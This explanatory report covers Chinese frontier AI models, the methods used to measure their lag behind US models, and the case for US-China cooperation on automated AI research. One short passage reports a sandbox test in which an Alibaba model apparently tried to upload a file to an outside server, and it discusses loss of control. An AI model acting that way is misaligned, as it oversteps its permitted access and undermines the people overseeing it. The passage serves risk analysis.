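# Chinese frontier AI and the case for US-China engagement on the risks of automated AI research

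## The developers, the models and the question

Frontier models are general-purpose AI systems at or near the highest capability that any developer has reached. They write software, work on scientific problems and carry out long office tasks with little supervision. Companies in the United States and China build nearly all of them. The American companies are ahead, though analysts dispute by how much, and both governments treat the gap as a matter of national strategy. AI systems also do a growing share of the work of building better AI systems, which raises the worry that development could move faster than people can check it.

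This raises the questions of how far behind Chinese frontier AI is and whether the United States and China should work together to contain the risks of automated AI research, even while they compete at it. People who argue about the second question usually rely on some answer to the first, although that answer does not settle it.

### The companies

The American companies that matter most here are Anthropic, which makes the Claude models; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it; and Google DeepMind, the Google laboratory that makes Gemini. In November 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first overall, GPT-6.2 Astra second and Gemini 4 Neon third.

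Chinese developers are more varied. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai specialize in AI, while Alibaba and ByteDance are large internet companies with income from other businesses.

DeepSeek became famous abroad in January 2025 with R1, a model that reasons through a problem in writing before it answers. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, credits the company with releasing such a model sooner than many American firms. V4.1-Flash-1017 was DeepSeek's newest language model as of mid-November 2026, according to the release list on its documentation site (DeepSeek, 2025). The original V4.1-Flash has 552 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training, also known as weights), and DeepSeek said that it beat several larger Chinese flagship models, according to China Economic Review's *DeepSeek launches smaller but faster AI model* (2026).

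Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro is far bigger, at 3 trillion parameters. Franzen (2026) reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that it was likely to become the strongest model anyone can download. Alibaba's Qwen4-Max has 2.4 trillion parameters, and its results are more mixed. On Alibaba's own charts, it narrowly beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on one coding test and lost to it by 48.5 to 59.6 on another, according to Stan (2026) in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*. Z.ai, the international brand of Zhipu, put GLM-5.4 on its subscription service for programmers before publishing the model's size, design or test results, according to TechNode's *Zhipu rolls out GLM-5.4 with vision and million-token context* (2026).

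ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, differs from the other developers. Its Doubao app had 419 million monthly users in September, more than any other Chinese AI app, but its main language model dates from June. The Chinese business outlet 钛媒体 reported in *豆包死磕“10万亿”* that the successor was due in August and had not appeared by early December. Zhu Wenjia, who leads the later stages of model training at ByteDance, said in a speech that the company is considerably behind the leading labs, 王 (2026) reported on 5 December in *事关AI大模型，字节罕见发声！*.

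| Developer | Leading model, early December 2026 | Released | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (US) | Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November | Closed |
| OpenAI (US) | GPT-6.2 Astra | Mid-November | Closed |
| Google DeepMind (US) | Gemini 4 Neon | 18 November | Closed |
| DeepSeek (China) | V4.1-Flash-1017 | 17 October | Open |
| Moonshot AI (China) | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 23 October | Open release promised for 4 November |
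| Alibaba (China) | Qwen4-Max | 16 November | Closed |
| Z.ai (China) | GLM-5.4 | 23 November | Subscription only at launch |
| ByteDance (China) | Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro | June, upgraded in September | Closed |

### Training a model and running it

Developers make a frontier model in two stages. In pretraining, they feed a network enormous amounts of text split into tokens, most of which are a short word or part of one. The network predicts each next token, and the training program adjusts the parameters in the direction that would have improved the prediction. After trillions of predictions, the network has learned grammar, facts, programming and a good deal of reasoning. Post-training then makes it useful. People or programs set it tasks and score its attempts, and the training program adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

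Pretraining compute grows with the number of parameters used for each token multiplied by the number of tokens, so doubling both roughly quadruples it. Zhu, citing industry guesswork, put the leading labs' pretraining data at close to 200 trillion tokens, a multiple of what Chinese companies use, and thought that AI models had written at least half of it. Generating data this way also takes compute, since producing 100 trillion usable tokens might mean generating 1,000 trillion and discarding the rest. A lab working at this scale therefore needs many chips before the main training run starts.

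A model also needs chips after training, since generating each token takes another pass through the network. Most large models now use a design known as mixture of experts, which divides the network into parts and runs only a few of them at a time. Moonshot's Kimi K3, the July predecessor of K3.1 Pro, has 896 parts and runs 16 at a time. Even so, Interconnects reported that Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions after K3 came out. ByteDance has the same problem on a larger scale. By one Chinese estimate that 钛媒体 cites, its Doubao cost tens of millions of yuan a day to run in May and brought in less than one million.

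This processing power is called compute. Each company has to divide its supply among training, experiments and users, so the number of chips it has is only a rough guide to what it can train. Interconnects argues that Chinese labs, which have far less compute than American ones, could put a larger share of it into training because fewer people were using their models. That argument was probably stronger before K3 became popular.

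### Export controls, distillation and open weights

Compute is also the main target of American policy pressure. US export controls restrict the sale of advanced chips and chipmaking tools abroad, and sometimes access to the models themselves. Their effect is hard to judge from outside. Alvin Graylin, a technology specialist interviewed for DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026), thinks the chip curbs forced Chinese labs to become more creative and efficient. Interconnects relays a secondhand claim, compatible with Graylin's, that the labs obtain meaningful amounts of training compute by getting round the rules.

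China may soon have controls of its own. In October its commerce ministry proposed requiring companies to get approval before sharing frontier models abroad. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#25)*, thought the reaction to the proposal was overblown, because open-source technology would be approved automatically under the draft. But they noted that Beijing could later use the same framework to regulate its AI industry.

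A lab that is short of compute can save some of it through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. The lab sends a stronger model many questions, records the answers (and the written reasoning, where available), and trains its own model to reproduce them. Labs everywhere do some of this, but the dispute is about doing it on a huge scale to a competitor's model without consent. Anthropic and OpenAI accuse Chinese labs of this, the White House made the same accusation in April, and Beijing calls it baseless, as DW reported.

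ByteDance says that it does not distil, and Zhu's reasons are more useful to an outsider than the accusations are. He said that a few trillion tokens of good distilled data quickly improve a model's abilities, but that the team can then no longer tell whether its own pretraining was any good. He also expects distillation to become less useful as models do more of their thinking in internal numbers that nobody can read. If he is right about pretraining, a distilled model might score close to its teacher even though its developer is much further behind in the ability to build the next model.

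Giulia Neaher of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, compared distillation to teaching pupils to pass tests. She nonetheless told DW that talent, infrastructure and resources explain most of Kimi's success, and Interconnects concluded that distillation contributed little to K3. Both judged from results because Moonshot's training data is not public.

Once a developer releases a model with open weights, anyone with enough hardware can download it, run it, alter it and train away its safeguards, and the developer cannot take it back. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can watch for misuse, block a customer or withdraw the model.

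According to Interconnects, Chinese labs turned to open release mainly because they needed adoption, attention and feedback. Xi Jinping endorsed the practice in a July speech at the World AI Conference, but labs can still depart from it. Alibaba announced in July that Qwen3.8 would have open weights, and four months later it kept Qwen4-Max closed.

### Automated research and loss of control

Automated AI research means AI systems doing the work of developing better AI, such as writing code and designing and running experiments. Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which came out in August, is a modest example. To improve at programming, a model needs many practice problems, each with a working computer set-up and a way to score the result, and building these by hand is slow. Z.ai gave much of the job to AI agents, which are models that act step by step through software tools. ChinaTechNews' *Z.ai Unveils GLM-5.3,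 a Revolutionary Open-Source Language Model* (2026) reports that the agents built simulated developer workstations and wrote programming challenges, which Z.ai then used to train GLM-5.3.

Z.ai automated only parts of the process, but one set of AI systems produced a good part of another's training material. If each improved model speeds up work on the next, the resulting loop is called recursive self-improvement.

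Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably oversee, correct or stop an AI system. It might begin with something like a small incident in October, when the AI company Cohere was testing Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open Alibaba model, in a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment). According to Stan's summary of Cohere's account, the model tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing.

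People had set up the sandbox and noticed the attempt, so this was not loss of control. But if an agent did something similar while writing training environments for its successor, at a company whose engineers had stopped reading most of the code, the successor could learn the behaviour. By the time anyone noticed, the engineers might be relying on that successor to look for the fault. Such events are also awkward between rivals. An American official could easily take the Cohere incident for espionage where a safety researcher would see a model misbehaving, and an outsider would struggle to tell which was right.

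### What the gap has to do with cooperation

Engagement on these risks could mean anything from officials comparing test methods to a binding limit on how far either side automates its research. The two governments have discussed AI officially, on and off, since 2023. What each thinks it can afford to agree to depends in part on how it sees the gap, and the available views are far apart. Interconnects put the lag at perhaps three to five months in July. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, reportedly told staff in November that the company might not catch up with the most advanced technology until 2029 or 2030, according to 钛媒体. (The two are less contradictory than they look. The first concerns the best Chinese model on public tests, and the second concerns what one company would need to do to draw level.)

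A large American lead can be used to argue either for or against an agreement. American labs could use some of the lead for safety work, slow down for six months if they had to, and still be ahead, so talks would bring little benefit and some risk of giving away know-how. But the lead would also let the United States offer restraint with little risk of falling behind, and a government that wants rules in place before both sides have dangerous systems might prefer to start early. The harder problem is persuading China, where any limit on frontier development could look like a plan to keep the country in second place.

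A small gap makes it riskier for the leader to slow down alone. A lab or country with a four-month lead that paused for six months would expect to end up behind, so anyone who thinks a slowdown may become necessary has a strong reason to want a joint one. Developers who are months apart will also run into the same hazards at about the same time, which gives them something concrete to compare.

Other people draw the opposite conclusion from the same small gap. According to DW, Washington expects whoever controls the most advanced systems to dominate militarily and economically. On that view, the US should respond to a narrow lead with tighter chip controls and faster development, and an agreement is dangerous because even modest cheating could decide the outcome.

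It is also possible that nobody knows the size of the gap very well. Kimi K3.1 Pro's mixed results make this plausible. In figures that Moonshot assembled and Franzen reproduced, it beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by 51.7 to 42.5 on a test of long programming jobs but lost by 38.1 to 68.1 on a test of scientific computing. A cautious government that sees such results may plan for the worst case, and if both governments do so, each will race against a rival it overestimates. Joint testing looks attractive in this case because it could reduce the uncertainty whichever country is ahead. A sceptic can answer that two governments that cannot measure what they want to limit will have trouble writing the limit down, and that each will favour whichever estimate suits it.

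The exact figure may also deserve less weight. The newsletter Interconnects describes the delay between closed frontier models and comparable open ones as a natural buffer that gives society time to prepare for a new capability before everyone has it. It argues that this is very little time, whether the delay is three, six or nine months.

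## How analysts turn test scores into months behind

To estimate that China is, say, seven months behind, an analyst chooses a set of tests, runs the models on them (or collects results from people who did), and merges the scores into one scale. The analyst then plots the best American and best Chinese scores over time and measures how many months separate the two lines. Every step involves judgement, and reasonable choices can change the estimate by several months.

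### Choosing and running the tests

The tests, which researchers call benchmarks, are fixed sets of tasks with a way of scoring them, such as science questions with an answer key or programming tasks that must pass automatic checks. Most benchmarks quickly stop being useful, because they can't separate the leading models once those models get nearly everything right. A benchmark on which every model scores zero can't separate them either. Tracking progress over several years therefore requires many benchmarks of different difficulty.

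The choice of benchmarks matters because models have different strengths. Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks when it launched Kimi K3 in July. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous newsletter writer scaling01 (2026) counted 24 of them as tests of vision or of work as an agent, and found none on long documents, cybersecurity or biology. A developer can reasonably choose tests that show what its model does well, but an average over that list would mostly measure vision and agent work.

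Scores also depend on how the tester words the prompt, which tools the model gets, how long it may reason and how many attempts count. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, runs most models 16 times on one set of hard science questions because the answers vary from run to run. It also points out that testers often don't report their prompts and settings, which makes it hard to find out why two testers got different results.

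Developers tend to report higher scores for their models than independent testers do. SPAR's *Close, But How Close?* (2026) compared 194 self-reported scores with independent results for the same model and benchmark. The self-reported scores were 5 percentage points higher on average, with no significant difference between American and Chinese labs. That is large relative to the US-China gap, which SPAR put at 1.4% to 6.8%, depending on the method. An analyst who took one country's scores from press releases and the other's from independent testers could therefore create or erase most of the gap.

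### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch merges its scores into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI builds from 41 benchmarks. The idea comes from research on exams. A pupil's mark depends on the pupil's ability and on how hard the paper was, so marks from different papers become comparable once the examiner has estimated both. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, write this as

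score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

C_m is the capability of model m, and D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b. The slope α_b sets how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

Raw scores are a poor guide to the distance between two models because the same difference in capability produces different score gaps on different tests. On the paper's scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. For WinoGrande, an old test of common sense with difficulty 0 and slope 1, the formula gives scores of 83% and 93%, a gap of 10 percentage points. For an imaginary harder test with difficulty 2.65 and slope 3, it gives 4% and 50%, a gap of 46 points.

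A program estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together. It starts from the same guess for every model and every benchmark, then adjusts all the numbers until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. The missing scores do little harm as long as the results overlap. Two models with no benchmark in common can still be compared if other models were tested on both models' benchmarks.

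The fit determines how far apart the models are but leaves the zero point and the size of a unit open. Adding 50 to every capability and every difficulty, for example, would change no prediction. Epoch AI therefore sets the published scale by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Differences in points are meaningful on this scale, but a score of 150 alone is not, and neither is "5% higher on the ECI". In theory, a step from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects that this evenness comes from the modelling assumptions and need not hold for capability itself.

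Measurements of the gap have two other weaknesses. First, a single number hides specialization. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on a programming benchmark and worse than predicted on one that uses images. Second, old scores change whenever Epoch AI refits the index to new data. GPT-5.5 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 were both released in April 2026. GPT-5.5 Pro led by 7.8 points in the table behind Epoch AI's comparison of open and closed models, which runs to late May, and by 10.7 points in Epoch AI's data of 1 September. At the frontier's recent pace, the extra three points amount to about two and a half months of progress.

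### Elo ratings and the Artificial Analysis index

Elo ratings, which come from chess, do without an answer key. On the Arena, a public website, people compare two models' answers and vote for the one they prefer. Each model's rating then depends on how often it wins and against whom. The standard formula gives the chance that people prefer model A to model B as

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

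where R_A and R_B are the two ratings. This is the same S-shaped curve as in the ECI, with a rival model in place of the benchmark. It measures something different, though. A voter who asks for a holiday plan may like one answer better without being able to tell which model could debug a large program. Epoch leaves Elo-style results out of the ECI because its formula needs scores between 0 and 1.

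Artificial Analysis uses a simpler method, a weighted average of test scores. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 5.0.1 of its index uses nine tests in four equally weighted categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general). The firm runs the models itself under standard conditions, which avoids the problem of combining scores from different sources. But people chose the weights, whereas the ECI estimates how informative each benchmark is as part of its fit. One of the nine tests produces an Elo rating, which the firm converts into a score before averaging. At the current settings, 100 Elo points on that test add 0.75 points to the index.

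The Artificial Analysis index also changes often. In June Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced three tests with newer versions, dropped one and gave more weight to agent work. In August Artificial Analysis (2026) changed the models that grade the answers, and scores rose slightly. A fair comparison over time therefore has to use a single version of the index. The choice of scale can matter more than anything else. For example, scaling01 put Kimi K3 about one and a half months behind on the Artificial Analysis index and about five months behind on the ECI.

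### Points, months and three ways to count them

Once every model has a score and a release date, the analyst keeps only the models that were their country's best when released. Plotted over time, their scores form two staircases, one American and one Chinese. The vertical distance between the staircases on a given day is the capability gap in points, and the horizontal distance at a given score is the time lag in months.

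The gap in scores is easy to read off a chart, but the lag in months is harder to measure because a Chinese model rarely has exactly the same score as a leading American one. DeepSeek's R1, released on 20 January 2025, scores 139.7 in Epoch's September data, and no leading American model had that score. OpenAI's o1-mini reached 136.6 on 12 September 2024, and its o1 reached 142.7 on 17 December. An analyst can match R1 to either model, or draw a line through the leading American models' scores and find the date at which it passes 139.7.

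| Matching rule | Date on the American side | R1's lag | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next model above | 17 December 2024 (o1) | 1.1 months | Too short |
| Fitted trend line | About 14 November 2024 | 2.2 months | Depends on the line; hides sudden jumps |
| Next model below | 12 September 2024 (o1-mini) | 4.3 months | Too long |

R1 had clearly passed o1-mini but had not reached o1's level, so matching it to o1 understates the lag and matching it to o1-mini overstates it. OpenAI presumably passed R1's level internally at some point between the two releases, when outsiders could not record the date. The two estimates differ by the time between the o1-mini and o1 releases, so a long gap between frontier releases makes the lag very uncertain.

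GPT-4 is the extreme case because it led the index for about a year, while no other model has led for much more than three months, according to Epoch AI. A Chinese model first matched GPT-4 in May 2024, and Epoch recorded a lag of 14 months, counting from GPT-4's release. Counting from the first model to beat GPT-4 would have given a lag of two to three months. The 14-month lag is the longest in Epoch's US-China series, which has a minimum of four months and an average of seven from 2023 to the end of 2025. The series matches each Chinese model to a US model with an equal or lower score, and treats scores within one point of each other as equal.

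scaling01 prefers trend lines, because they lean neither way and also show whether the lag is growing. They have their own problem, which is that somebody has to decide where the line starts and what shape it has. Epoch's September analysis has the frontier rising by 6 points a year before reasoning models arrived in September 2024 and by 14 afterwards. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI put the change in April 2024, from about 8 points a year to about 15. A line can also miss the newest model by some distance. For Kimi K3, scaling01's matches above and below gave 4.4 and 5.3 months, while the trend lines gave 6.1, outside that range.

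All of these are backward-looking lags, which measure how long ago the leader was at the follower's present level. A government may care more about the forward-looking lag, which is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present level, and the two can differ a lot. On the day R1 came out, o1 was the best American model. No Chinese model scored higher than o1 until an Alibaba model did in late July 2025, more than seven months after o1's release. With Epoch's one-point tolerance, DeepSeek's May update of R1 had already matched o1 a little over five months after o1's release. People who heard in January that China was one to four months behind might reasonably have expected a match by spring. But a forward-looking lag is a forecast until the follower catches up, and it will be wrong if either side's pace changes.

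### Eight points, four months and seven months

Epoch's comparison of open and closed models shows how much the matching rule can affect the estimated lag. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch compared the best open-weight model with the best model of any kind. The average gap was 8 points and the average lag was four months. But at 14 points a year, an 8-point gap would correspond to a lag of about seven months.

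Most of the difference comes from how Epoch defined catching up. Because ECI scores are estimates, Epoch repeatedly drew random samples from its benchmark results and refitted the index to each one. It counted an open model as level with an older frontier model if the open model scored higher in at least 5% of the refits. This rule is generous because a model that is probably worse can still count as level. When Epoch instead required the open model to have the higher score, the lag rose to six months.

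The remaining one-month difference is too small to need much explanation. Epoch's 90% interval for the gap runs from 7 to 11 points, which at 14 points a year is a range of six to more than nine months. Dividing the gap by a yearly rate also assumes that the frontier rises smoothly, but it moves in jumps.

So both figures can be right, because they describe different things. Four months is the time since the frontier was last not clearly better than the best open model. Seven months is the time the frontier needs, at its recent average speed, to gain 8 points. Someone who wants to know how much time the leader has in hand should probably use six or seven, because the four-month figure treats a difference that Epoch could not prove as no difference at all. (If the frontier speeds up, the same 8 points will be worth fewer months.)

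These figures compare open models with closed ones, not China with the United States. Some American models are open, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, and some Chinese models are closed, such as Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus, which is available only as a service. The two comparisons give similar results when the best open models are also the best Chinese models. That was nearly true at the start of 2026, but it is less true now that Alibaba keeps its flagship closed.

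Epoch found that open models were three months behind on average between January 2023 and October 2025, while Chinese models were seven months behind over almost the same period. Part of the difference comes from open models made outside China, such as Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, which had the highest score of any open model when it came out in July 2024. Differences in the matching rule may explain some of the rest.

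### What the 2.7% gap means

The most widely repeated figure of 2026 is a percentage, not a number of months. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey from the university's institute for human-centred AI, concluded that the performance gap between the US and China "has effectively closed", with the top American model ahead by 2.7%. The evidence was two Arena ratings from March, 1,503 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 1,464 for ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview. The 39-point difference is 2.7% of the lower rating.

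Under the Elo formula, a 39-point lead gives the American model a 56% chance of winning a vote, against 50% for two equal models. Expressing that lead as a percentage is meaningless, because an Elo scale has no true zero. If the Arena had started everyone 1,000 points lower, the same two models would have 503 and 464, and the gap would be 8.4%, although people would vote exactly as before. The percentage also depends on which rating is the divisor. Stanford HAI reports one 49-point gap between closed and open models as 3.3% in its summary and 3.4% in the chapter, apparently because it divided by the higher rating in the summary and the lower one in the chapter.

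The Next Web (2026) wrote that the gap had "collapsed to 2.7%" and compared this with gaps of 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points in May 2023. The older figures come from benchmarks scored out of 100, so the comparison mixes two units. The ratings that Fortune (2026) reported for May 2023 allow a like-for-like comparison. GPT-4 was rated above 1,300 and the best Chinese model below 1,000. A difference of 300 points means that people would prefer GPT-4 about 85% of the time. The fall from 85% to 56% supports Stanford HAI's view that the Arena gap has shrunk a great deal since 2023.

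The gap may not have closed. The best American rating rose from 1,405 in February 2025 to 1,503 in March 2026, or about 7.5 points a month. At that rate, a 39-point gap is about five months of progress. This is a rough estimate from two dates, but it suggests that "2.7%" and "five months behind" could describe the same pair of models.

### Where the errors come from

Benchmark questions often end up on public websites, and developers train their models on text from the web. A model may therefore have been trained on the questions, or even the answers, before the test. Researchers call this contamination. It raises scores without raising ability, and outsiders who cannot inspect the training data have trouble telling by how much. Its effect on the gap depends on whose models were trained on more of the test material, which nobody outside the labs knows.

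A developer can also tune a model to a test without seeing the questions, by training it on thousands of practice tasks written in the style of a popular benchmark. The model then improves more at that style than in general. Epoch cites evidence that open-weight models do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, plausibly because open-weight developers tune harder to the public ones. If so, public scores make the gap look smaller than it is. A high Arena rating may also partly reflect practice. Stanford HAI cites research by Singh and colleagues, who found that extra Arena-style data improves a model's results on tests derived from the Arena. Private tests help, and Artificial Analysis uses 657 unpublished tasks for one part of its index, but outsiders cannot check a private test for mistakes.

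The effort a tester puts into getting the best from a model is harder to correct for. A model that reasons for longer, or has better software for running code and keeping notes, will usually score higher. Giving every model the same basic set-up treats them equally but can lower the score of one that works best with particular tools. Testers also have limited budgets, and scaling01 notes that most benchmarks are run without trying to draw out a model's maximum performance. A typical score also doesn't show how much compute a model used. Two models can get the same score when one used several times as much compute as the other, which matters for a country short of chips.

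The models that outsiders cannot test may matter most. Epoch gives a model an ECI score only if it has results on at least four benchmarks, and labs do not always release their best systems. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, though its staff had been using a version since 24 February, and it published a score only on its own variant of the ECI. scaling01 converted that score to about 161 on Epoch's scale. Adding the model did not change Kimi K3's backward-looking lag, because K3 still matched the same older American models, but it raised the score that Chinese labs had to reach. A leading model that outsiders cannot test can therefore widen the gap in points without changing the most commonly quoted number of months.

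Chinese labs have unreleased models as well, so this error could make the gap look either smaller or larger than it is. Epoch and scaling01 both expect it to understate the leaders' advantage. Companies also choose when to release a model, so its release date can be later than the date they had the capability. scaling01 suspects that American labs spend longer on safety tests before release, which could add another month to the real lag.

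## What tests of Chinese models have found

Most outside testers who measured the gap in 2025 and 2026 put the best Chinese models four to eight months behind the best American ones. The best-known exception is a claim from July 2026 that the gap had shrunk to weeks. The claim was based on real scores, but a government test of the same model a week later gave evidence against it.

### Where things stood in 2025

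Epoch AI calculated that Chinese models lagged US models by an average of seven months from 2023 to 2025, but the gap widened sharply in the second half of 2025. In July, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B scored 145.3 on the Epoch index, two points behind Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI had released about two weeks earlier. Each score could be off by two or three points, so the two models may have been level. Chinese progress on the index then stalled. Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek all released new flagship models between September and December, and all three scored about 145. Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 154 in November, widening the gap from two points to nearly nine in four months.

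The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing body, found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model when it came out in November 2025. But it still lagged the leading American models and was only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, measures their performance on software tasks, which are closer to the work of building AI. It estimates each model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. METR found that DeepSeek's mid-2025 models had about the same time horizon as frontier models from late 2024, which implies a lag of somewhat more than half a year.

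METR has published little on Chinese models since. It skips some releases because its capacity is limited, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A LessWrong post from spring 2026, *Some (over) simplified explanation to the METR anthropic article*, found DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking in METR's older data but no Chinese models in the newer set.

The post also used the older data to estimate how many tries a Chinese model needs to match an American one. If a model solves a task with probability p, the chance that at least one of n tries works is 1 − (1 − p)^n. A Chinese model that solves a task 29% of the time therefore needs two tries to match an American model that solves it half the time. Two tries were enough for most of the pairs in the post, but not for Kimi K2 Thinking to match Claude Opus 4.5. The calculation assumes that the tries are independent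 and that somebody can tell which one worked. The second condition often holds for code with automatic checks but mostly not for open-ended research.

Time horizons have also started growing faster, so the same lag in months now means a larger gap in the length of tasks models can handle. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons double about every 3.6 months. At that pace, a model seven months behind can handle tasks about a quarter as long.

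### DeepSeek V4 Pro and the eight-month estimate

The most detailed official test of a Chinese model came in spring 2026. CAISI (2026) ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five areas and concluded that it performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months older.

| Area | Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 32% | 46% | 71% |
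| Software engineering | SWE-Bench Verified | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| Software engineering | PortBench (unpublished) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| Natural sciences | GPQA-Diamond | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private set) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 96% |
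| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 96% | 94% | 99% |

Two of the nine tests, PortBench and the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, were unpublished. CAISI built PortBench, in which a model must rewrite a command-line program in another programming language. The ARC-AGI-2 puzzles come from the ARC Prize Foundation, which calls the set semi-private because a few outside parties may have seen the tasks. CAISI also put together CTF-Archive-Diamond, but it took the 285 hacking challenges from a platform that Arizona State University developed.

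CAISI combined the results using a method related to Epoch's. On the resulting scale, 200 extra points roughly triple the odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. So on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6, which was only about two months older, on all three mathematics tests and on FrontierScience, and was close behind on GPQA-Diamond and SWE-Bench Verified. It trailed by 14 to 17 points on CTF-Archive-Diamond, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. CAISI gives each of the five areas equal weight, so those three of the nine tests make up half of the total. An analyst who left them out would find the two models about level and report a lag of two months.

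DeepSeek's own results look much like that shortened list. CAISI reads them as showing V4 Pro on a par with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. DeepSeek's own estimate was more modest than its results suggested, placing it three to six months behind.

The Artificial Analysis index also gave a milder picture of the gap than CAISI did. At the end of April, V4 Pro scored 52, according to Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026). Kimi K2.6 and a model from the phone maker Xiaomi had the highest open-weight score, 54, while GPT-5.5 scored 60 and the next-best American models 57. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* compared Artificial Analysis' chart, which shows a fairly steady gap, with CAISI's, in which the gap seems to widen. The two charts may disagree less than they appear to, because CAISI's text describes a US lead of roughly eight months, and the vertical gap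 between two lines that stay eight months apart grows if both get steeper.

In these tests, DeepSeek's V4 Pro usually cost less to run than American models. CAISI found it cheaper on five of seven benchmarks than GPT-5.4 mini, the cheapest comparable American model. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found a far larger difference when it compared V4 Pro with bigger models. One long hacking exercise cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and an estimated $1.19 with V4 Pro, according to UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*.

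That British study also measured how far V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 lag behind closed models. UK AISI tested both on 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each, and then on simulated networks they had to break into. On the short tasks, V4 Pro matched a closed model released five months before it, and GLM-5.2 matched models four months older. On the simulated networks, GLM-5.2 was nearly seven months behind and V4 Pro did worse. UK AISI put the overall lag at four to seven months for the best open models, down from six to ten through most of 2025. It said it had probably underrated them slightly, because it hadn't tuned its set-up to get the most out of them.

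### Kimi K3 and the claim that China had caught up

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. By scaling01's count, it beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks in Moonshot's launch material, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. Fable 5 and Sol were the best publicly available American models.

Independent rankings were nearly as favorable. K3 scored 57 on the Artificial Analysis index, compared with 60 for Fable 5 and 59 for Sol (Artificial Analysis, 2026). It scored 53%, the highest of any model, on a test of automated workflows in business software, and came third on a test of professional work in fields such as finance and law, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*. On the Arena, K3 ranked first for building web pages. In the Arena's general text ranking, it finished ahead of Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, according to Axios' *China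 just erased America's AI lead*.

In June David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, put the American lead at six to nine months, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). Ryan Fedasiuk, a fellow at the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, now thinks such figures are out of date. He wrote in the report *China has caught up in frontier AI* that the gap had closed to something like "a matter of weeks", according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. In The Washington Post's *As China advances in AI, Trump faces a new test*, he said that if the trend continued, the race would be about deploying frontier capability rather than building it.

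Fedasiuk's figure is a fair reading of those rankings. K3 beat the spring's flagship American models and lost only to models that were weeks old. But the rankings favoured K3's strengths, and scaling01 found a lag of about five months on Epoch's broader index. A ranking of web pages would also miss K3's weakness on hallucination rate, which measures how readily a model gives a wrong answer instead of admitting that it doesn't know. K3's rate was 51%, up from 39% for K2.6, according to Artificial Analysis (2026).

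A week after the launch, the British and American governments published a joint test of K3's hacking ability. ExploitBench, a benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model 41 real flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model has to turn each flaw into a working attack, called an exploit. It earns credit for milestones along the way, first for crashing the program, then for reading and writing its memory, and finally for running any code the attacker likes.

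*China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reported that K3 scored 32.2% in a test of cyberattack ability, compared with an average of 76.2% for the leading American models and 24.4% for GLM-5.2. The American models reached the final milestone on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, while K3 never reached it.

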